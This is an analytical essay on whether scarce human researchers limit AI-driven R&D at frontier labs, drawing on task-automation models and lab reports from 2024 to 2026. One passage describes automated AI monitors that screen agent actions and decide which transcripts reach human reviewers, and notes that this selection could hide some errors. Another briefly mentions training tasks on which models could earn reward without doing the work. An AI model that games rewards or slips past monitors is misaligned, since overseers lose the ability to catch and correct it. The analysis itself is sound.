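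The delay matters more if AI is taking over tasks quickly. In Tadepalli's baseline, each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, and the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At those rates, about 70% of the tasks that only humans could do when a researcher was hired would be automated six months later. Research judgement will probably be automated more slowly than METR's well-specified tasks, but a lab that expects anything close to this pace has a reason not to hire people for work that AI may soon do.

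Newcomers also take up researchers' time, which is already scarce. The same growing lab has about 0.54 recent arrivals for each established employee. If each arrival needs five hours of help a week, established staff spend an average of 2.7 hours a week providing it. If only a quarter of the established staff know enough to teach research judgement, those people each spend nearly 11 hours a week on it, more than a quarter of a 40-hour week.

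### Poaching, acquisitions and transfers

Labs can avoid much of the training by hiring from one another. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists a prominent researcher from Meta's Superintelligence Labs among OpenAI's recruits. CRN's *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (2026) covers people who left OpenAI and other companies for Anthropic. Anthropic began with seven former OpenAI employees, according to Observer.

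If a lab with 1,000 researchers hires 200 from a rival of the same size, the limit on its research speed rises by 20% and the rival's falls by 20%, but the industry has as many researchers as before. The move can still speed up the most advanced work if the lab that gains people is ahead or has more chips for them to use.

Poaching can't account for most of the growth since 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic together went from about 460 employees to nearly 10,000, so most of these people must have come from outside the two companies. But poaching could account for many of the most experienced hires, in which case the industry's supply of research judgement has grown much less than its headcount.

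Stock makes it harder to poach researchers. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, which relays an interview with CNN, reports that very few people leave Anthropic because they know what they would give up. According to the article, about 5,100 employees, or 96% of the staff, have company stock worth over $1 million. Stock could also eventually reduce the number of researchers if people who can now sell it decide to stop working. There isn't much sign of that so far, although Anthropic let selected shareholders, including employees, sell about $4.7 billion of shares in April 2026, according to IBTimes UK.

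Acquisitions can bring in people who weren't already working at a frontier lab. Anthropic made its first acquisition in December 2025, buying the developer-tools firm Bun, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). The Straits Times lists several by OpenAI, including agreements in March 2026 to buy Astral, which makes Python tools, and the AI security start-up Promptfoo. These purchases add engineers who already work well together, but most of them are experts in software tools, and coding is the part of research where AI already does the most work.

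A large company can also transfer people internally. Google or Meta could move an engineer from advertising to AI research without a new visa or a recruitment process, and the engineer would already know the company's systems. Such transfers add to the number of people working on frontier AI, but like retraining a lab's existing staff, they help only if those people can do the tasks AI can't.

### Would labs want more people?

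Anthropic could afford a far larger staff. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Hale puts its personnel costs for the third quarter at $1.7 billion, so the money would cover staff at that rate for about 19 years if the company didn't also need it for computing. Mint reports that revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, but this average doesn't show what one more employee would add. Rai reports that Anthropic's explanation is partly that employees use AI agents for work that would traditionally need larger teams.

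AI could therefore make a lab want fewer people, or it could make more projects worth doing and so raise the demand for staff. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models both effects. A lab has a leader with a fixed amount of judgement, C, who directs an amount of execution, X, such as coding, experiments and data collection. Output is C^(1−b) × X^b, where b is between 0 and 1, so extra execution helps less and less. (Fourie writes β for b, but β has another meaning in Tadepalli's model.)

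People do the execution tasks that AI can't. If AI costs a fraction r of what a person costs and does a share s of the tasks, then the cost of execution, relative to having people do all of it, is 1 − (1 − r)s. The lab keeps adding execution until one more unit is worth no more than it costs, which makes X proportional to

[1 − (1 − r)s]^(−1/(1−b)).

Staff other than the leader is X(1 − s). Automation makes X larger and 1 − s smaller. With Fourie's benchmark values of b = 0.6 and r = 0.1, the formula gives these multiples of the levels without AI:

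| Share of execution automated | Execution | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 24 | 4.8 |
| 93% | 93 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

Staff rises until AI does about 93% of execution, then falls. The general formula for the peak is

s* = (b − r)/(b(1 − r)).

When Fourie varies b between 0.4 and 0.8 and r between 0.05 and 0.20, the median threshold is 0.91, with a 90% interval of 0.75 to 0.97. If AI costs too much (r at or above b), automation never increases the team. If people must always do more than about 7% of execution in the benchmark case, staff never falls, because automation stops before the peak. If they must always do 5%, staff falls by only about 4%.

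The threshold isn't directly comparable with α, because it leaves out the leader's judgement and counts only automation that the lab has adopted. But frontier labs are probably below it, since people there still spend a lot of time directing and reviewing AI's work. If so, further automation should make them want more staff. Their hiring is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence, since companies whose revenue grows this fast would probably hire anyway.

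Fourie built the model for research teams in general and assumes that the lab can hire as many people as it wants at a fixed price. If competition for researchers pushes up pay, a lab will hire fewer than the table implies. The model also has little empirical support yet. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through December 2025 and found no detectable link between AI progress and the number of authors on their papers. Fourie's explanation is that social scientists did not widely use coding agents until around the end of 2025.

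The leader's judgement also limits output, and hiring more assistants doesn't remove that limit. With b at 0.6, 10% more execution raises output by about 6%, while 10% more of both execution and judgement raises it by 10%. Fourie warns that people may learn judgement by doing execution, in which case automation could reduce the supply of future leaders. A lab that stops hiring junior researchers because AI can do their work might save senior staff many hours of teaching now, but have fewer people able to direct its research several years later.

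## What people at AI labs still do, and how their jobs changed from 2024 to 2026

Fourie's model separates judgement from execution, but in 2024 the same people usually did both, and execution took up much of their time. For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, four of whom had worked on large language models at a frontier lab or on a leading open-source model. All eight said that engineering and debugging could be very time-consuming. Six said that planning and choosing hypotheses were extremely important to a project, though these seemed to take little dedicated time. One interviewee kept a spreadsheet of training jobs by hand and had to look up how to submit each one.

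They all expected that over the next five years AI would mainly take over coding and debugging, while people would keep forming hypotheses and interpreting results. They disagreed about how much this would help. Two thought that by 2029 agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) would turn a plain-language description into a working experiment, which could automate half or more of their work. Another considered a productivity gain of 20% to 50% extremely optimistic. The two optimists were closer to right, at least on coding, and much of what they forecast had happened by 2026.

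### From writing code to directing agents

Until early 2025, Anthropic's engineers mostly used AI by asking a chatbot for short pieces of code and copying them into their files. In February 2025 the company launched a preview of Claude Code, an agent that can edit and run code itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase in the low single digits before that launch and above 80% in May 2026. That month, one employee said they hadn't written any code for about five months.

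The 80% is a fairly cautious count because it includes only lines that reached production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude, and the tracing misses some. Some of the remaining lines came from other software, so people typed less than 20%. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 90% that Mint took from the listing prospectus for September may therefore reflect a wider count as well as further automation.

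Google's figures rose similarly. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google later put the share at 50%, then 75%. These figures cover the whole company, including search and advertising, so they are weak evidence about how DeepMind's researchers work. Chan and colleagues also quote a Google statement that the company uses AI to some degree in almost all technical design and research ideation.

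People at Anthropic also began to steer Claude less, which can't be inferred from a high share of AI-written code alone, since a person could still specify and check every line. According to *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, the number of human messages per task in Claude Code fell from 6.2 to 4.1 by August 2025, while the number of consecutive actions Claude took without human input more than doubled. Task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale over the same period.

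Not all of this work replaced something people used to do. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* describes a survey of 132 engineers and researchers that Anthropic ran in August 2025. They said they used Claude in 60% of their work, and that 27% of the work they did with it wouldn't have been done otherwise. In a later example, from April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so Anthropic gained a more reliable product but didn't save four years of an engineer's time, and the engineer spent some time supervising the work.

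### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026, mentioned earlier, comes from its R&D Automation Index. The index, published that September, rates 378 task categories. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). The shares below are for August 2026, and those for AL3 and below follow from Anthropic's statement that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

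| Level | What AI does | What a person does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or a minor part | Most of the work | under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of the task | Directs it closely | about two thirds |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a high-level prompt | Supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Everything, from finding the problem to deploying the solution | Nothing | 0% |

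Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% six months later. That is a very fast rise, but people still directed AI closely on most tasks, and Anthropic found no measured area where AI worked fully autonomously.

The 26% matters more for human hours than the 90%, because at AL3 a person has to stay with the task and keep giving directions, while at AL4 the same person can start several tasks and look at the results later. *When AI builds itself* considers a future in which people spend most of their time setting direction, which it treats as a single-digit percentage of the work. The index suggests that Anthropic hadn't reached that point in August. Its researchers probably still spent much of their time guiding AI through work whose purpose was already settled, and better models could make much of that guidance unnecessary without learning to choose research questions.

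Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, based on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI judge AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. Written records could also mislead a human rater. If an engineer quietly redid part of a task that Claude had supposedly completed, Slack might hold no trace of it.

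Another problem with weighting the categories by staff time is that the index can fall even when AI does as much as before. Suppose a team spends 80 hours a week on coding and 20 on judgement. If AI leads all the coding, the index is 80%. But supervising the coding might now take only four hours a week. If Anthropic updated the weights to match, coding would account for four hours out of 24, and the index would fall to 17%. Fixed weights avoid this, but they gradually stop matching how staff spend their time. Comparing the index over several years would require knowing which method Anthropic uses.

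Some outside evidence suggests that AI mostly assists people at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026 assessing whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR concluded, among other things, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He said that many of METR's conclusions match his own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

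### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set OpenAI's research priorities. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

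AI agents apparently still need a fair amount of human supervision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. This figure covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out any time people spent on failed ones.

How much this limits research depends on how long each intervention takes. A person who spends ten minutes on each task that needs help can handle 36 such tasks in six hours. If understanding what the agent did and fixing it takes two hours, they can handle only three. OpenAI's definition of an intern fits both cases, but one person could supervise twelve times as much work in the first as in the second.

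### The tasks that stay with people

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested how far agents can get without this kind of help. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

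Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question their own way may judge other answers harshly. Anthropic and OpenAI have also since released stronger models. Still, the agents failed where Owen's interviewees would have expected. The table compares what those eight people thought in 2024 with evidence from 2026.

| Task | How easy to automate, as seen in 2024 | Evidence from 2026 |
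|---|---|---|
| Writing code for experiments | Easier | AI writes most code at Anthropic and Google |
| Debugging | Easier | AI fixes many faults quickly but fails some hard research cases |
| Making existing code run faster | Unclear | Claude far exceeds a skilled person's result for a day's work |
| Allocating computing power | Unclear | Very little is public |
| Interpreting results | Harder | Experts rejected both of the agents' results in Kirgis and colleagues' test |
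| Choosing research questions | Harder | People still do this at Anthropic and OpenAI |

AI most clearly exceeded the interviewees' expectations at **making code faster**. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to speed the code up without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs didn't necessarily get 52 times faster. The task also has a score that the model can check after every attempt, which most research lacks.

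**Debugging** was less uniform than the interviewees suggested. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would have taken a person two or three days. In May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks that employees gave it in Claude Code, up from 26% six months earlier, though another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded. On the other 24%, people presumably had to correct it, take over or give up.

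The crashes made it obvious that something was wrong, and Claude could tell when it had fixed the problem. A training run can also finish normally but produce a slightly worse model than it should have, and somebody then has to decide whether there is a bug or the idea didn't work. GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which suggests that much of this work remains for people.

Interpreting results and deciding what to do next may be the best-studied kind of judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken what turned out to be a detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's step or the researcher's was better. Anthropic's best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

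These moments favour the model, because Anthropic picked ones where the researcher had made a mistake. On 127 other moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Leaving ties aside, a model with these success rates would beat the researcher overall only if more than about two thirds of the researcher's choices were of the weaker kind. That seems unlikely for good researchers, so AI was still far from taking over the decision. But researchers who ask the model for a second opinion might avoid many of the detours and keep their good decisions, though they would spend some time reading the suggestions.

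**Choosing questions** is the task with the least evidence of automation. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000.

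The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so a lab that relied on the 97% result alone would have overestimated what it had found.

Anthropic doubts that this remaining work will protect human jobs for long. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that rare large insights matter less than people think. It also suspects that AI may lack research taste for a while and then acquire it, as happened with explaining jokes. The rise from 51% to 64% gives this some support. However, that is progress in choosing the next step of an investigation someone else has already chosen, and choosing the investigation itself could be much harder.

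**Allocating computing power** has probably become a larger part of senior people's work. Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue, so someone has to reject most of them. The company also has to divide its chips between serving customers and running experiments. Ten of the 25 researchers in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) raised limited computing as a reason for labs to keep their best research models to themselves. A model could forecast how much revenue each use of the chips would bring in. The company's leaders would still have to decide how much revenue to give up for faster research, and they may not want to delegate that decision even to a very capable system.

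**Final approval** now relies on AI for much of the checking, and people see only part of it. An automated reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. In a test on past incidents affecting the Claude website, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. People still review code too, and their reviews have become a bottleneck. Oversight of AI agents depends even less on people. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, nearly six for every employee. An AI monitor checks each action before it happens. Another system sends roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

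No staff could read 100,000 transcripts a week, so sending one in 2,000 to human reviewers is a reasonable way to use scarce human attention. But the reviewers then judge only what AI has selected, so they may never see a kind of mistake that the monitoring system misses.

### What researchers expected, and how the work feels now

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of the rise in AI-led work. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had previously worked at one. Seventeen of the 25 described much the same path, in which models become very good at coding and then at AI research. On this path, AI first speeds up researchers but still depends on human oversight, then handles parts of a project by itself while people control the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. One professor predicted that by the last stage people would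 be the bottleneck and companies would do everything they could to remove them.

Anthropic's figures for August 2026 fit the middle of this path quite well. The interviews are better evidence of how people close to the work pictured it than of how common each view was. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the researchers recruited partly from people who had published on AI self-improvement. The academics interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the interviewees from frontier labs.

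Anthropic's employees believe AI has made them much more productive. In the August 2025 survey, they reported a gain of about 50%. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using the company's best internal model put the figure at around 12 times, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

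If the answers were accurate, work that took an hour without AI would have needed 15 minutes of a researcher's time in March and five in October. However, the October figure comes from informal Slack polls, which METR considers very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey in a risk report, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed the questions.

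Productivity figures don't measure some drawbacks of the new job. One of Owen's interviewees argued in 2024 that writing the code yourself is part of understanding new work, because you see each decision and can retrace it when something goes wrong. An Anthropic employee has since described this problem, writing that on days when everything breaks, they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. Another missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other and now ask of Claude. If a researcher has to reconstruct an agent's decisions before judging an odd result, some of the time saved on coding is spent at this later stage.

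Automation may also change how people learn the job. Anthropic's junior staff have usually started with tasks that someone else specified, then designed their own approach to a goal, and only later decided which problems were worth working on. Claude is strongest at the first kind of work and increasingly good at the second. New employees may therefore have to direct agents early on, with less experience of the work they are directing. Fourie's worry about the supply of future research leaders would apply here, but the change is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

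### What the labs don't publish

The labs' job adverts are of limited use for tracking these changes. Denain and Hutcheson's count from March 2026 shows how many open roles were in research, but research engineers in 2024 and 2026 can have the same title and do very different work. No frontier lab appears to publish how many of its staff mainly write code, supervise agents or choose experiments, or how those numbers have changed since 2024.

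Most of what is known comes from what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls these releases patchy, and Tadepalli notes that each developer reports different statistics. Anthropic's index measures the share of work at each level of supervision, OpenAI's intervention rate measures how often people stepped in on a certain kind of task, and Google's code share measures neither, so the three can't be compared.

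METR saw staffing data, employee surveys and results for unreleased models, but could make only part of this evidence public. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, where one would look for signs that human hours were running short.

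The most useful missing figure is probably how many hours researchers spend on each kind of task. In 2024, Owen proposed measuring this. Anthropic must have at least an estimate, since it weights its index by staff time. If it published those weights for several dates, outsiders could see whether researchers were spending more of their time choosing questions and judging results, or still spending most of it on supervision.

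## How far moving staff to the unautomated tasks helps

When AI takes over most of a lab's coding, the people who wrote it have time for other work. The human ceilings calculated so far assume that the lab moves all of that time to human-only tasks and that everyone is equally good at them. If either assumption fails, the lab's real limit is lower, sometimes much lower.

### What moving staff is worth

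Suppose two labs each have L researchers and unlimited AI labour, and that before AI both spread their staff evenly, so that every task received L of work. In the first lab, everyone stays where they are. The automated tasks drop out of the average as before, and each human-only task still gets L. Research capacity is

R = [(1 − α)L^(−p)]^(−1/p) = L(1 − α)^(−1/p) = L(1 − α)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

In the second lab, everyone moves to the human-only tasks, and each of those gets L/(1 − α). That is 1/(1 − α) times as much work as in the first lab, so capacity is larger by the same factor:

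R = L(1 − α)^(−σ/(1 − σ)) × 1/(1 − α) = L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

This is the human ceiling. Moving staff to the unautomated tasks multiplies capacity by exactly 1/(1 − α), whatever the value of σ. The comparison is calculated from the task model and is not one of Tadepalli's results. The table gives capacity as a multiple of L when AI can do 80% of the tasks.

| σ | Nobody moves | Half the released hours are usable | Everyone moves |
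|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 0.61 | 12 | 37 | 62 |

As σ approaches 0, all of the gain comes from moving staff to the unautomated tasks. A lab that left its people in place would gain nothing from unlimited AI labour, because the human-only tasks would go no faster. When σ is 0.61, AI labour alone raises capacity 12-fold, and moving staff multiplies that by five. A lab that grew its staff 2.4-fold a year, the recent pace, would need about 22 months to get the same fivefold gain.

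Moving staff to the unautomated tasks helps less when there is less AI labour, because the automated tasks still benefit from human labour. At a σ of 0.61, moving everyone raises capacity about 4.5-fold with 1,000 AI workers per researcher, 3.4-fold with 100, and 1.9-fold with ten.

Moving staff also affects whether progress can speed up by itself. If nobody moves, the ceiling rises more slowly as AI takes over tasks, and Tadepalli's capability returns shrink to σ times their usual value. The baseline of 3.45 falls to about 2.1, which is still above one. At a σ of 0.3, the returns fall from about 1.9 to about 0.6, so progress at the ceiling would slow down even if automation continued at the baseline pace. A lab that can use a fixed fraction of its released hours eventually gets the full returns, because those hours go to fewer and fewer tasks.

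### Why some released hours are unusable

Before automation, the staff spent αL of their work on tasks that AI now does. If a fraction u of that work becomes useful work on human-only tasks, each of those tasks gets L + uαL/(1 − α), and the gain from moving is

1 + uα/(1 − α).

With α at 80% and u at one half, the gain is threefold, which gives the 37L in the table.

Directing AI uses some of the hours that automation releases. At Anthropic, AI does about two thirds of research and development under close human direction, and a person can't choose experiments while steering an agent. If directing AI takes a quarter of the released hours, u is 0.75 and capacity falls from 62L to about 50L.

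People may also keep doing work they like. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, shows that a firm paying by the hour can set a minimum time for each task but can't stop workers from spending extra time on the ones they enjoy. The firm may then automate an enjoyable task partly to limit the time workers spend on it. Many engineers enjoy programming, so some could go on polishing code that AI would have finished adequately. The problem is probably smaller at AI labs than at firms that pay by the hour, since labs generally pay salaries and Gans finds that a sufficiently detailed salaried contract removes it.

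Ability is likely to matter more. If people who move to choosing experiments are on average a quarter as productive at it as those already doing it, u is 0.25 and capacity is about 25L. If they also spend a quarter of their released hours directing AI, capacity falls to about 22L, little more than a third of the ceiling.

The standard models leave out differences in how well researchers do particular tasks. Benjamin Jones assumes "for simplicity" that research labour is equally productive at all tasks. Tadepalli's model does the same, so enough first-year students could match Alec Radford on any human-only task. Tadepalli acknowledges a similar weakness on the AI side, where doing a task outstandingly counts the same as doing it adequately at lower cost, and considers this more acceptable for a single task than for research as a whole. The assumption seems reasonable for debugging but much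 less plausible for choosing a research direction, where one good choice can be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

Forethought cites a survey in which AI researchers' median guess was that a staff of top researchers would give a sixfold speed-up. The result suggests that researchers differ greatly in talent. If a lab's best people already choose most of the experiments, adding typical colleagues to that task would help much less than the formula implies.

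Even equally able researchers can duplicate each other's work. Five people looking for promising changes to the training data will sometimes pick the same one. Tadepalli accounts for this duplicated effort with a parameter, λ. At λ = 1, a fivefold rise in research capacity makes progress five times faster, but at λ = 0.7, only about three times faster. The historical data don't give a separate value for λ, so the size of the loss is unknown.

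Retraining can make some hours usable later, although, as with new hires, AI may take over a task before the person has learned it.

### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, gives a general reason why expertise moves slowly. A firm can quickly sell a machine or move it to another project, but each person starts out knowing very little and absorbs knowledge at a limited rate. As a field accumulates knowledge, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it. They can study longer, or they can specialize more narrowly and rely on colleagues for the rest.

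Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip design. According to the history Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did, so freeing up Hoff's and Mazor's time would not have produced the chip.

Jones found signs of the same pattern in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the age at which inventors first patented rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Solo inventors also became steadily less likely to change technological field between patents. The evidence on age is the weakest of the three, because he found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they weren't a random sample.

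Changing jobs within an AI lab is usually a smaller step than moving from one technology to another. An engineer who has spent three years keeping training runs alive already knows a lot about how they fail. Research on large language models is also young, so it has fewer decades of results to learn than chip design. But Jones found that inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge specialised more, though they started inventing at nearly the same age. If AI research follows that pattern, labs will have more specialists, who will be harder to move to other tasks.

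AI may make retraining easier. In later work, Jones suggests that its ability to combine knowledge from many areas could be an essential advantage in research. An engineer new to a topic can ask a model to explain the relevant papers and find earlier attempts at the same idea. This should shorten the time spent learning what is already known. It is less clear how much AI helps engineers judge which of several unpublished ideas will still work in a full-size run.

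### When people concentrate on fewer tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives the most hopeful account of redeployment. In an O-ring model, the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks. When a machine takes one over, the worker uses the time saved on the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism.

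Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week on five tasks, eight hours each, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. AI takes over three of the tasks and does them exactly as well as the researcher used to. The researcher now has 20 hours for each of the other two, does each 2.5 times as well, and produces 6.25 times as much as before. (The numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism.)

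If AI then takes over a fourth task, again at the researcher's original quality, output falls from 6.25 to 5 times the old level. The researcher now does the last task five times as well as at the start, but AI does the fourth much worse than the researcher had been doing it. Gans and Goldfarb point out that automating one task changes the return to automating the others. When a lab moves staff to the remaining tasks, it raises the standard AI has to meet on them, so people may keep some of those tasks well after AI can do them as well as people did in 2024.

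Gans and Goldfarb also find that automation may be worthwhile only if a firm automates several tasks together, even if AI improves smoothly. Automation could therefore free many staff hours at once, leaving a lab little time to prepare people for new work.

The example generously assumes that twice the time gives twice the quality. Somebody who thinks about an experiment for five days instead of one will probably choose better, but not five times better. If useful work grew only with the square root of the time spent, moving everyone to the unautomated tasks at 80% automation would raise capacity by a factor of 2.2 instead of 5, and the 62L would become about 28L.

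### Anthropic's staff moves in 2026

Labs can move people quickly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, starting in early April. Its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The 150 engineers were roughly 4% of the company, based on Revelio Labs' headcount estimates.

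The move was a response to growing security risks, and nothing suggests that AI had left these engineers with spare time. Most of them presumably went to work fairly close to what they already knew. Researchers also left work on new models, moving from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results) to safeguards and security. The episode shows that a lab can reassign engineers within weeks when it considers the work urgent, but it is weak evidence that those engineers could do the research tasks AI can't.

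A second case from the same spring is closer to research. Anthropic was producing practice tasks for reinforcement learning faster than it could check them. Automated tools flagged suspicious ones, such as tasks on which a model could earn the reward without doing the work, but a person had to decide each case. In April the company froze changes to these tasks for about a month. The people who had built the tasks spent that time testing and fixing them, while other teams rebuilt the checking system. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and reinstated them only after fixing them.

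In this case human judgement had become scarce, and the company got more of it by temporarily stopping other work. It helped that the people it assigned already knew the tasks they were checking. But more hours of review raise capacity only if the reviewers make good decisions. Some human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

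### If only a few senior people can do the last tasks

Sceptics of redeployment can still expect a small group of people to limit the pace of research. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) describes how automation can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. In a lab, the person who chooses the experiments would keep that job, but the engineer who ran them wouldn't necessarily get a similar one.

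The task model gives an estimate of how much this matters. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, unlimited AI labour and 80% of its tasks automated. Another 2% of the tasks need senior judgement, and anyone can learn the remaining 18%. In the middle row of the table, 20 senior people do the judgement tasks and already spend all their time on them. In the bottom row, 80 senior people do these tasks, and they have gone from spending a quarter of their time on them to spending all of it.

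| Who can do the judgement tasks | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 researchers | 5 | 10 | 62 |
| 20 senior people, already full-time | 1 | 5 | 51 |
| 80 senior people, moved from quarter-time | 4 | 9.9 | 62 |

The middle row supports the sceptics if σ is low. When σ is near 0, the lab does no more research than it did before AI, even though hundreds of people have moved to human-only tasks. At 0.61, the loss is under a fifth, because plenty of work on the other tasks largely makes up for the shortage of senior judgement.

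In the bottom row, the problem nearly disappears at either of the two higher values. The most useful hours to free are those of people who already have good judgement and so need no retraining. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how much automatable work senior researchers still do. Owen's interviewees said in 2024 that planning was extremely important but took little dedicated time, which suggests there was plenty of room to move hours then. Some of that room may have gone since, as senior researchers took on more supervision and more decisions about computing power.

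This reserve also runs out. Suppose AI takes over the 18% of tasks that anyone can learn, leaving only the 2% that need senior judgement. At a σ of 0.61, the lab's capacity would be about 450L if only the 20 senior people could do those tasks, and about 22,700L if all 1,000 researchers could. The shortage of senior judgement would therefore reduce capacity by 98%, compared with less than a fifth at 80% automation. As a result, training more people in research judgement may look like a poor use of senior staff's time until there is too little time left to do it.

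## How human thinking speed and waiting for decisions slow research

Even if all 1,000 researchers in the last example had excellent judgement, decision latency (the time work waits for a person to decide) could still slow a project. As with the training-data project, extra staff can't shorten a series of decisions when each one depends on the previous result.

### Twenty steps, one after another

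Suppose a project has 20 successive steps. Each takes 8 hours of work, such as writing code and running a small test, and then 4 hours for a person to interpret the result and decide what to do next. The project takes 240 hours, or six weeks at 40 hours a week. If agents cut the work in each step to 10 minutes, the work goes 48 times faster, but each step still takes 4 hours and 10 minutes. The whole project then takes about 83 hours, so it goes only 2.9 times faster. Even if the work took no time, interpreting results and making decisions would still take 80 hours.

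The lab may have enough people to run hundreds of these projects at once, but a sequence of ten, each building on the one before, would still take about 833 hours.

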